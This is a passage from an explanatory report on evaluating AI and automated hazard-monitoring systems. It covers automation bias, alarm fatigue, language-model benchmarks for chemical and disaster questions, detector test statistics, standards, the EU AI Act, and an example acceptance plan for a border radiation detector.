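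Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they followed the advice and moved the sample to the other side of a 25 per cent threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but overturned 38 correct judgements, about 7 per cent of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the errors larger, which is a concern for emergency work.

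People can also trust a tool too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An agency therefore can't assume it knows which mistake its staff will make.

### Ignoring a right output

Alarm fatigue is a failure to respond to alarms after receiving too many of them. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. The share of false alarms is even higher in a search for a lost radioactive source, and all of BioWatch's alarms up to 2014 were false.

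In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after mannequins in a simulator while a monitor raised alarms. Half of them received 18 alarms, of which eight required action. The other half received 11, because the researchers had removed seven that required no action. The first group dealt with 68.9 per cent of its alarms and the second with 86.7 per cent. This difference does not necessarily indicate fatigue, because the first group missed only five or six alarms on average, and these could all have been among the ten that required no action. The error rates are better evidence of fatigue, though each group had only 15 people. The first group mishandled 9.5 per cent of the alarms it dealt with, compared with 2.6 per cent in the second. Such experiments are uncommon, and most of the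 research reviewed in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* relied on questionnaires.

More false alarms do not always lead to more misses. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people each judged 50 computer-security alarms. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86 per cent for the other. The median participant in each group recognised about 85 per cent of the real ones. But the group with more false alarms took 40 per cent longer, and only a third of the alarms its median participant escalated were real, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. Each person in the 86 per cent group had only seven real alarms to find, so a moderate drop in detection could easily have gone unnoticed.

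Hazard monitoring involves much rarer events. In *Human Factors in Security*, Speed, Woo and colleagues at Sandia asked student interns to look for a perfect letter T among similar shapes in 1,000 trials. When only the last trial contained a perfect T, 1 of 13 interns found it. These were preliminary results from an artificial task. In a follow-up, *Characterizing Human Performance* (2021), Speed, Wheeler and colleagues used videos of alarms at a simulated facility. The intruders were too easy to spot for the study to measure detection usefully, but the 12 participants still showed signs of a bias towards answering "no threat" when threats were rare.

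The Sandia researchers concluded that making operators clear every alarm individually may cause them to miss more real threats. When alarms arrived in quick succession, the menus for classifying each one overwhelmed even the console's developer.

### Language models in the operations centre

Language models could reduce how much an operator has to read. *DispatchMAS* (2025) describes research systems that classify emergency calls by urgency, assist with triage (deciding how urgently each person needs care) and summarise conversations between callers and dispatchers. Models could also find the relevant page of a manual or draft a public warning for an official to approve.

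Operators and language models can use only the information that reaches them. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for DHS, reports that much of the information in emergency management exists only on paper, on sticky notes or in conversations. Agencies also keep data in separate systems, so nobody has a complete and current picture. If a hospital phones to say that it can take no more contaminated patients, and an officer writes this on a sticky note, a model that summarises the electronic log will still list the hospital as available.

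Barr and colleagues also regard hallucination, in which a model produces false or invented information, as a barrier to using language models where errors have serious consequences. They recommend better training data, but disaster records have gaps, especially for small local incidents. Better training data would not help with the sticky note, because the model needs information about what happened a few minutes earlier.

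### Tests on chemical and disaster questions

American responders at a chemical spill rely on the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page printed manual. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested how well six language models could give the same advice from memory. The test covered 100 of the guidebook's 1,035 chemicals, with separate questions on six subjects such as first aid and protective clothing. Another model compared each answer with the guidebook and gave it 1 point if it was perfect, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

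The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 52.7 per cent. This could mean that about half its answers were perfect or that nearly all were partly correct, and the difference would matter greatly to a responder. GPT-4o also correctly answered 63.9 per cent of 865 multiple-choice questions from hazardous-materials quizzes. On the three quizzes about CBRN and chemical safety, the six models averaged 46.5 per cent.

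Numbers were a particular weakness. Where the guidebook gave one, such as an evacuation distance, the models supplied a number of the right kind only 20 per cent of the time. Surana and colleagues measured the error in these numbers as

(1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

where yᵢ is the guidebook's value and ŷᵢ the model's. GPT-4o scored 2.0, the lowest error of the six. If the guidebook says 330 feet, a model that says 990 feet has an error of 2, while one that says zero has an error of only 1. The measure therefore treats a wasteful overestimate as worse than a dangerous underestimate.

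Newer models have superseded all six. In *DisastQA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including some more recent ones, on 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster. The models answered under three conditions: from memory, with a passage containing the answer, and with that passage mixed among four distracting ones. For 200 open-ended questions, people checked what share of the key facts each answer included. The table compares GPT-5.2 with Gemma-7B, a small model that an agency could run on its own computer.

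| Material supplied | GPT-5.2, multiple choice | GPT-5.2, key facts | Gemma-7B, key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 87.1% | 72.9% |
| Correct passage and four distracting ones | 96.7% | 93.5% | 69.7% |
| Correct passage only | 99.7% | 94.6% | 89.7% |

Chen and colleagues write that performance "degrades sharply" when the material is noisy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by only three percentage points, but its wrong answers rose from about 7 to 66 out of 2,000. Gemma-7B's answers were less complete with the mixed passages than with no passages. The mixed passages always included the correct one, which a search tool might fail to find in a real emergency. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2.

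Two studies of medical triage found opposite errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. In 50 answers about high-risk cases, they recommended care that was not urgent enough 4, 8 and 11 times respectively. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

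In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly how to triage telephone callers. The main problem was that the models recommended care that was too urgent, in up to 44 per cent of cases. The researchers' system makes the model choose one of the guidelines that nurses use and work through its questions. On a subset of cases where direct questioning led to over-triage up to 50 per cent of the time, the system over-triaged at most 2 per cent, and it rarely recommended too little care. The researchers work for the company Vstorm, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

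### Plausible answers that are wrong

A language model can invent an evacuation distance or repeat one from an old edition of the guidebook. Letting the model search the current edition addresses both problems if the search finds the right page. If the search returns the page for a chemical with a similar name, the answer will be wrong even though it matches that page.

Small errors in a summary can be harmful. If a summary changes 100 metres to 100 feet, the safe distance shrinks to about 30 metres. If it drops the "not" from "do not use water", it reverses the advice. Automatic scores based on similar wording can miss such errors because nearly all the words still match. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B scored well on one of these measures while leaving out more facts than the best models. Even GPT-5.2 sometimes omitted figures such as the number of casualties.

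In the chemical test, the models also did worse with common names, which people use in an emergency. They averaged 60.5 per cent on tasks involving common names, compared with 91.7 per cent when converting between formulas and other systematic names. The names may not account for the whole gap, because Surana and colleagues gave the models a worked example only for the systematic ones.

Conflicting reports are harder to summarise. If a caller reports chlorine and a fire crew later reports ammonia, the summary "chlorine leak, crew on scene" reads well but hides the disagreement. People make similar mistakes, as when news reports presented a presumed cause of the Chernobyl spikes as established. A model's tone gives little indication that its summary is wrong. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* found in 2025 that the best models outperformed the best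 human chemists on average, but were overconfident and struggled with some basic tasks.

### Sources, second methods and fallbacks

Training users does not remove automation bias. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received GPT-4o advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

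Showing the source lets an operator check the advice, but only if checking is quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistake when doing so took extra effort. A display should therefore show the guidebook's own sentence beside the model's version, and the spectrum and its background beside the isotope's name.

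Operators also need raw data to be arranged usefully. The security operators whom Speed and colleagues interviewed wanted to know the location and type of each sensor in alarm. The researchers realised that the order of the alarms mattered too, because wind sets off sensors at random, while an intruder sets them off along a path. A map of when each alarm began would show the difference, and could also help an officer distinguish a moving plume from scattered faults.

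A second method can catch errors that a person misses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on scores from three other language models. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show whether the accuracy figure or the rating made the difference.

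The value of checking a model's answers with a second method depends on how independent that method is of the model. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the check misses one error in ten, 1 per cent of the answers are wrong and undetected. If the check learned from the same material as the model and misses half the errors, 5 per cent of the answers are wrong and undetected. Language models from different companies probably share much of their training material, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement with a measurement from a different type of instrument.

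An operator can give a partly independent judgement by recording it before seeing the tool's advice. The experts in the tumour-cell study did this but still abandoned 38 correct judgements. When the operator and the tool disagree, taking a new measurement is more useful than looking at the same screen again.

The fallback has to work when the model, the network or the power fails. It can be a printed guidebook, a telephone line to a specialist or a detector's built-in alarm, and staff need to practise using it. They also need it when the model is working but withholds an answer. A system like Janiszewski and colleagues' has an advantage here, because nurses can keep following the same guidelines by hand.

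### When fast advice is better than none

Surana and colleagues quote US government guidance that decisions in the first few minutes often determine whether a response succeeds. Looking up a chemical can take several of those minutes. Suppose fast advice saves t minutes, each minute of delay causes harm h, and the advice is wrong with probability q, causing extra harm W. Acting on it is better than waiting if

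qW < ht

If the advice saves five minutes and a wrong answer does as much harm as 50 minutes of delay, the advice has to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. If responders can quickly reverse the action, so that a mistake does only as much harm as 10 minutes of delay, an error rate of up to 50 per cent is acceptable.

Responders can keep people away from a spill before anyone has identified the chemical. This makes fast advice less beneficial than in the comparison, which assumes that responders would otherwise do nothing while they wait. They also need to keep checking after they act so that they can correct mistakes before they become lasting.

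By this test, SPEEDI's incomplete forecasts at Fukushima were worth acting on, because choosing a different school as a shelter would have done little harm. Giving people an antidote after an unconfirmed identification is harder to justify, because the drug can harm them. Advice that an area is safe also needs confirmation, since keeping people out for another ten minutes usually does far less harm than sending them back into a plume.

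## Testing before deployment

An agency has to find out before an emergency how often a system's fast advice is wrong, so that it can judge whether the advice is worth acting on. Testing usually begins with stored data and ends with the new system running unattended beside the old one. Later tests are more realistic but slower and more expensive, so they include fewer hazards.

### From stored data to silent operation

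The easiest test is to run the model on held-out data, which its developers kept out of training. This can expose a poor model within minutes, but it doesn't show how the model handles conditions missing from the whole dataset, and data leakage can inflate the score. In the national laboratories' report on search algorithms, Bandstra and colleagues explain that a model trained and tested on sources behind 0, 2, 4 and 6 inches of shielding will look better than it would at 3 or 5 inches. They recommend reserving some thicknesses for testing, and also suggest checking that the model's confidence rises as the source gets stronger.

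Testers can get many more encounters by adding simulated signals to a real background recording, as BD21's developers did. In radiation work, this method is called source injection. For each moment of the recording, a program calculates how many photons from the source would reach the detector, given the distance and the material in between. It then calculates the average number of counts the detector would register and adds a random number with that average. A few hours of recording can supply hundreds of encounters of known strength, as well as a false-alarm rate. Bandstra and colleagues explain that simulation errors are often much larger for the background than for the source, so using a real background removes many of them. However, if the recording contains a real source that nobody knew about, a correct alarm counts as a false one.

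A related method tests the software inside a commercial instrument. RASE, a program from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, takes a long measurement of a radiation source and thins it out to resemble many short ones. The manufacturer's "replay tool", a copy of the instrument's identification software, then analyses them. Moore, Kriss and colleagues (2021), in *Using Replicative Assessment of Spectroscopic Equipment (RASE) Software to Develop Virtual Radiation*, compared the results with earlier laboratory tests of three handheld identifiers and a backpack detector. The results matched for only some combinations of instrument and source. For one instrument, the simulated spectra produced far more false identifications than the real ones had. The simulation may not be the cause, because that instrument's replay tool also gave different results from the instrument on the original recordings.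 RASE tests only identification, not detection, and at the time it could not simulate drift.

Laboratory tests expose the real instrument to licensed radioactive sources at measured distances. *Guidebook for Standards-Based Testing of Radiation-Detection Systems* (Pibida, Forrester and colleagues, 2019) advises laboratories to measure false alarms first and keep the same settings for the source tests. Otherwise, a supplier could use a high alarm threshold for the false-alarm test and a low one for the source tests. Tests that might damage the instrument, such as drop tests, come last.

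To find out whether heat or vibration has affected an instrument, laboratories usually take ten readings before and ten after, and accept a change of up to 15 per cent in the average. Pibida and colleagues point out that random scatter can distort this comparison. To check for a fall, they calculate

t = (x₂ − 0.85x₁) / √[(s₂² + 0.85²s₁²) / n]

where x₁ and x₂ are the averages before and after, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n the number of readings in each set. The instrument fails if t is below −0.86. Suppose the average falls from 100 to 80. If both standard deviations are 8, t is −1.5 and the instrument fails. If both are 25, t is −0.5 and it passes, although its average has fallen just as far. The test assumes that an instrument is acceptable until the readings prove otherwise, so noisy readings work in the supplier's favour. The guidebook's remedy is to take more of them, 96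 in each set instead of ten for an instrument this noisy.

Laboratories that test chemical and biological detectors often use simulants in place of real agents. These tests can show that air reaches the sensor and that the alarm reaches the control room. They are weaker evidence that the detector can identify a real agent, because a classifier can recognise a simulant and still miss the agent.

Field trials also test the system in weather and traffic, with the people who will use it. They can reveal that an officer cannot read the display in sunlight or that a nearby radio causes false counts. But each encounter takes time to arrange, and the trial covers only the weather that occurs during it. Pibida and colleagues recommend recording outdoor conditions every hour and checking the detector against known sources if the temperature goes outside the range measured beforehand.

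In silent operation, the new system receives live data but nobody acts on its output, and operators continue to rely on the existing system. Like the plan to run BD21 beside BioWatch, this measures the false-alarm rate well but the detection rate hardly at all, though testers can inject simulated sources into a copy of the live data. Silent operation also cannot show how operators will respond to the alarms, and a short trial may include little rare weather. Bandstra and colleagues report that it rains about 5.3 per cent of the time in New York and 0.6 per cent in Las Vegas, so a 30-day trial would include about 38 hours of rain in New York and four in Las Vegas.

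### How many trials are enough

If a detector's true detection rate is p, the chance that it detects the source in all of n independent trials is pⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is at least 90 per cent, a tester chooses n so that a detector with exactly that rate would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

A run of 29 trials without a miss therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99 per cent at the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss. The table also shows how many more trials a test needs if it allows a few errors.

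| Misses or false alarms allowed | Trials to support 90% detection | Trials to support 99% detection | Hours to support fewer than one false alarm per eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 24 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 38 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 51 |

The shortest test is often a poor choice because it rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true detection rate of 98 per cent has only a 56 per cent chance of completing 29 trials without a miss. It has an 88 per cent chance of passing the 61-trial test, which screens out poor detectors just as well. A detector that averages one false alarm per day has a 37 per cent chance of passing the 24-hour test and a 64 per cent chance of passing the 51-hour test.

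All these figures assume that trials are independent. Suppose a tester sets up a source three times and takes ten readings each time. If one reading succeeds, the other nine in that position probably will too. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that the results are worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of readings in each group and ρ the correlation between them. With n at 30, m at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the 30 readings are worth about 5.5 independent trials. Thirty successes would then support a detection rate of only about 58 per cent. Bandstra and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with moving detectors, which record several spectra as they pass a source. These belong to one encounter and count as one trial.

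A large number of trials does not show how a system performs in conditions that the test left out or barely covered. If a detector succeeds in all 290 trials in dry weather and all nine in rain, the 299 successes together suggest a detection rate of at least 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, the nine trials in rain support a minimum rate of only 72 per cent for that condition, and the test provides no evidence about snow.

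Statistical software can also produce misleading intervals. The scoring criteria that the US Domestic Nuclear Detection Office (2016) developed for identification algorithms include the percentile bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the test results and records how much the score varies. This works well with a mixture of successes and failures. But if a test has ten results and all are successes, every sample will also score 100 per cent, so the interval has no width. An exact calculation shows that ten successes out of ten only support a success rate of at least 74 per cent. The criteria also weight radionuclides differently, which can make the overall score more relevant, but a buyer should still see the result for each one.

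### What ANSI N42.34 requires

ANSI N42.34 is the American standard for handheld radionuclide identifiers. The active edition, IEEE's *American National Standard Performance Criteria for Handheld Instruments* (2021), sets requirements for radiation performance and for resistance to weather, electromagnetic interference and rough handling. NIST's *Testing and Evaluation Protocol for Handheld Radionuclide Identifiers* (2010) shows how laboratories applied the 2006 edition. The instrument had to identify 18 radionuclides, both bare and behind 5 mm of steel, within two minutes. The list included medical, industrial, natural and nuclear materials. An answer counted as wrong if it included an unexpected radionuclide, even alongside the right one. Other tests used two sources at once, a raised thorium background and sources at an angle of 45 degrees. The instrument also had to indicate when it could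 not identify something, which many classifiers in research papers cannot do.

NIST excused laboratories from nine of the 36 combinations of radionuclide and shielding because of problems with the required sources. The other 27 combinations, at ten trials each, require 270 trials. If an instrument got all 270 right, the results would support an identification rate of about 99 per cent averaged over those combinations, but only 74 per cent for any one of them.

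The sources also had to be fairly strong. NIST's *Testing and Evaluation Protocol for Handheld Radionuclide Identifiers* (2013) specifies a field of 50 microroentgens per hour above background, or about 0.5 microsieverts per hour, which is higher than the IAEA's range for natural background. An officer who has found a source and can hold the instrument next to it may get a reading this strong, but a detector may not get one from a passing lorry.

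In *Validation of ANSI N42.34*, Lorier (2014) tried out a draft revision of the standard on a commercial radionuclide identifier at Savannah River National Laboratory. The draft's false-alarm test lasted five hours and allowed up to two alarms. An instrument that averaged three false alarms every eight hours would pass this test about 71 per cent of the time. The draft also required that the instrument identify no radionuclide in at least nine of ten trials with no source present. An instrument that made a false identification in 20 per cent of trials would pass 38 per cent of the time.

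The trial also exposed a problem with the wording. With no source present, the identifier displayed "Unknown" in every trial, and Lorier could not tell whether the draft counted this as a pass, so the instrument could have scored either ten out of ten or zero. An officer might take "Unknown" to mean that there is nothing to identify or that there is an unfamiliar source.

The standard is still useful despite these weaknesses, because it ensures that instruments meet the same basic requirements and covers practical faults that studies of algorithms ignore, such as a display that officers cannot read in the cold. But IEEE's *Performance Criteria for Hand-held Instruments for the Detection and Identification of Radionuclides* (2003) warned that passing did not prove an instrument could identify every isotope in every environment. Bandstra and colleagues likewise describe the ANSI standards as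 minimum requirements that leave out today's hardest scenarios.

### Standards for chemical detectors

The closest equivalent for portable chemical detectors is ASTM E2885, *Standard Specification for Handheld Point Chemical Vapor Detectors (HPCVD)* (2021). It gives vapour concentrations in parts per million, as do the Acute Exposure Guideline Levels, which estimate the airborne concentrations that would cause discomfort, lasting harm or death after a given exposure time. A buyer can therefore compare the lowest concentration a device can detect with the concentration that would injure someone.

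Fixed detectors have their own ASTM standard, E2933, *Standard Specification for Stationary Point Chemical Vapor Detectors (SPCVD)* (2021). Under it, manufacturers document which chemicals their detectors can find and verify this by testing, with test methods available from DHS and the Department of Defense. The specification leaves manufacturers, buyers and users to determine any requirements specific to the installation site. A buyer should therefore ask who did the tests and whether the full results are available. A 2011 study by the research organisation MITRE identified 339 chemical sensors but found them hard to compare because there was too little independent data on, for example, sensitivity and false alarms.

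ASTM's proposed *Revision of E2885-21 Standard Specification for Handheld Point Chemical Vapor Detectors (HPCVD)* would expand the standard to cover new threats and instruments, detectors carried by drones and ground robots, and requirements for communications and information security.

### When the software changes

A test result for a radiation identifier applies to one version of its software. NIST's protocols require the test report to state the software and firmware versions, and the 2010 protocol forbids changes to the radionuclide library during testing. Pibida and colleagues also prohibit unplanned software changes after testing begins. If someone adjusts a setting and the laboratory cannot rule out an effect on earlier results, it must repeat those tests.

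These rules suit software that stays the same until someone installs an update. Moore and colleagues say that updated algorithms and libraries need retesting, and recommend a few laboratory measurements for any new algorithm to check that the simulated results can be trusted. Retraining a neural network changes the algorithm even if the supplier keeps the same product name, so the old certificate is weak evidence of how the new version performs.

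The rules fit less well with a model that updates itself. The adaptive method of Jones and colleagues refits its background model every ten minutes, which is too often to repeat a laboratory test each time. A tester can instead keep the updating procedure fixed and test its results over time. For example, the tester could run the detector for a day in one place, move it to another, and expose it to a set of sources before and after its first update there. The tester would then repeat this with a weak source present during the update, to see whether the model treats it as background. The certificate would cover the updating procedure and the range of conditions tested, and a change to either would require a new certificate.

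### Readiness levels and risk frameworks

Large buyers also judge whether a technology is ready for use. A technology readiness assessment usually rates each critical component from 1 to 9. Level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principle, level 4 that a component works in the laboratory, and level 6 that a prototype works in a realistic environment. At level 7 the prototype works in the actual operating environment, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in actual use.

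A detector could reach readiness level 7 by working in a railway station and still raise too many false alarms for the staff to handle, because the level doesn't measure error rates. Each level also applies only to a particular use. For example, the military record of BD21's particle sensors was weak evidence that a civilian system was ready when that system also depended on an untried algorithm.

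The result also depends on who does the assessment, because a programme's own staff have reasons to want a high score. GAO compared DHS's 2020 guide with eight GAO best practices and found too little detail on how assessors would remain objective and independent. It recommended adding such practices to the guide and following them for BD21 before major purchasing decisions. DHS agreed.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It groups risk management work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For a gas detector, governing would include deciding who can take it out of service, and mapping would include listing the places and people that depend on it. Measuring covers tests like those above, and managing covers the response to their results. Under the framework, organisations should document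 the conditions in which their test results do not apply, and show that a system can fail safely when used beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework sets no minimum detection rate, so an agency that follows it in full could still buy a poor detector.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. They advise developers to consider the consequences if the AI fails and how much it does without human involvement. A program that sorts maintenance records needs less scrutiny than one that controls a safety system. The paper relies heavily on established nuclear engineering principles, which require a plant to remain safe when a single component fails. The same approach suits hazard monitoring, where a simple count-rate alarm could keep working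 if the classifier stops.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, fire or medical services or sets their priorities, and triages emergency patients. They also include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task.

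Many hazard-monitoring tools are not on this list. A language model that ranks emergency calls about a chemical spill is high-risk, but a radiation detector that checks lorries at a border is not itself listed. A gas detector could be covered if it protects a listed type of infrastructure or is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the place and setting where the system will be used. Someone who trains a detector entirely on simulated spectra would therefore need to show that these resemble the spectra at the site. The Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, resistance to data poisoning and adversarial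 inputs, and a statement of accuracy in the instructions. It does not specify an appropriate detection rate for a given use.

Under the Act, developers of models that keep learning have to limit the risk that a system's biased outputs become its future training data. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the developer specified the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. An adaptive background model could qualify for this exception if its developer had documented and tested the limits of its updates.

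AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. The exemption ends if a civilian service starts using the same system, so a fire brigade could not claim it for a detector that the army developed.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties for the listed uses will begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. An agency that buys a detector before the duties apply and wants equivalent requirements will have to write them into the contract.

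### An acceptance plan for a border crossing

Suppose a border agency wants to buy a sodium iodide detector for the crossing that the lorry carrying the caesium gauge passed through. Its neural network raises the alarm and identifies the isotope, and its software recalibrates the energy scale automatically. The existing detector will stay in service during the tests.

The agency first writes down the operating conditions. Lorries pass at up to 10 km per hour, the air temperature ranges from −20 to +40 °C, and natural background radiation can double in rain. The agency chooses four isotopes (caesium-137, cobalt-60, barium-133 and iodine-131) and sets a reference strength for each, based on the weakest source it needs to find. It fixes the software version and the alarm threshold before the first test and does not let the supplier see the results until testing ends.

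| Requirement | Test | Result needed | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 61 passes with each isotope | No more than 2 misses for each | Detection rate of at least 90% |
| Identification | The same 61 passes | At least 55 correct names for each | Identification rate of at least 80% |
| False alarms | 720 hours of silent operation | No more than 74 | Fewer than one per 8 hours |
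| False alarms in rain | 36 rainy hours within those 720 | No more than 3 | Fewer than one per 4 hours |
| Unlisted isotopes | 29 passes with isotopes that the supplier does not expect | No listed isotope named | Wrong names less than 10% of the time |

To keep the passes as independent as possible, the testers use three units of the detector, spread the work over at least ten days, and vary the lorry, its load and the order of the isotopes. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, so they adjust its distance from the detector to keep the signal constant. Officers check every alarm during silent operation and record those from legal radioactive cargo separately. These do not count as false alarms, but they determine how many officers the crossing needs.

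A detector needs a true detection rate well above the 90 per cent limit to have a good chance of passing all four detection tests. If the true rate is 98 per cent for every isotope, the chance of passing is only about 59 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, the chance is about 91 per cent.

Stress tests then cover conditions that may not occur during the trial. For each of the first four conditions in the next table, the testers make 14 passes with a caesium source. If the detector detects all 14, the result supports a detection rate of at least 80 per cent under that condition. The ranges for drift and peak width follow the advice of Bandstra and colleagues for detectors of this type.

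| Stress | Acceptable response |
|---|---|
| Energy scale shifted by 10% in either direction | Detects the source after recalibrating |
| Peaks 15% wider than normal | Detects the source |
| Detector at −20 °C and at +40 °C | Detects the source at both temperatures |
| Source added to a recording of heavy rain | Detects the source |
| Radiation field too strong to measure | Reports an overload |
| Loss of power, network or detector signal | Reports that monitoring has stopped |

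The agency rejects the detector if it fails any line of either table. A good average across isotopes does not make up for missing barium, because a real source will be one particular isotope. The agency also rejects the detector if a screen shows normal radiation while the detector is not measuring, or if the supplier has trained the network on any of the test data. A supplier that fails can return only with a documented correction, because repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A detector with a detection rate of exactly 90 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test for one isotope at the first attempt, but a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

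After installation, officers check the detector every month with a known source. The contract also lists the events that require new tests.

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New software version, isotope library or training data | All stored passes, 29 live passes without a miss, and a week of silent operation with no more than 13 false alarms |
| New alarm threshold | All stored passes and a week of silent operation |
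| New crystal or photomultiplier | Detection, identification and stress tests |
| Move to another crossing | 720 hours of silent operation |
| More than 90 false alarms in 30 days, or a failed monthly check | Whichever tests fit the cause |

The agency keeps the raw data from all 244 passes with the four listed isotopes, so it can run any new software version on the same measurements. This reveals small changes better than new passes would, because differences between lorries do not affect the comparison. Suppose the old and new versions agree on 235 passes, and of the other nine, the old version alone detects eight and the new version alone detects one. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The agency would then keep the old version in service and send the eight missed passes to the supplier. Once the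 supplier has trained on them, they can no longer serve as test data, and the agency has to record new ones.
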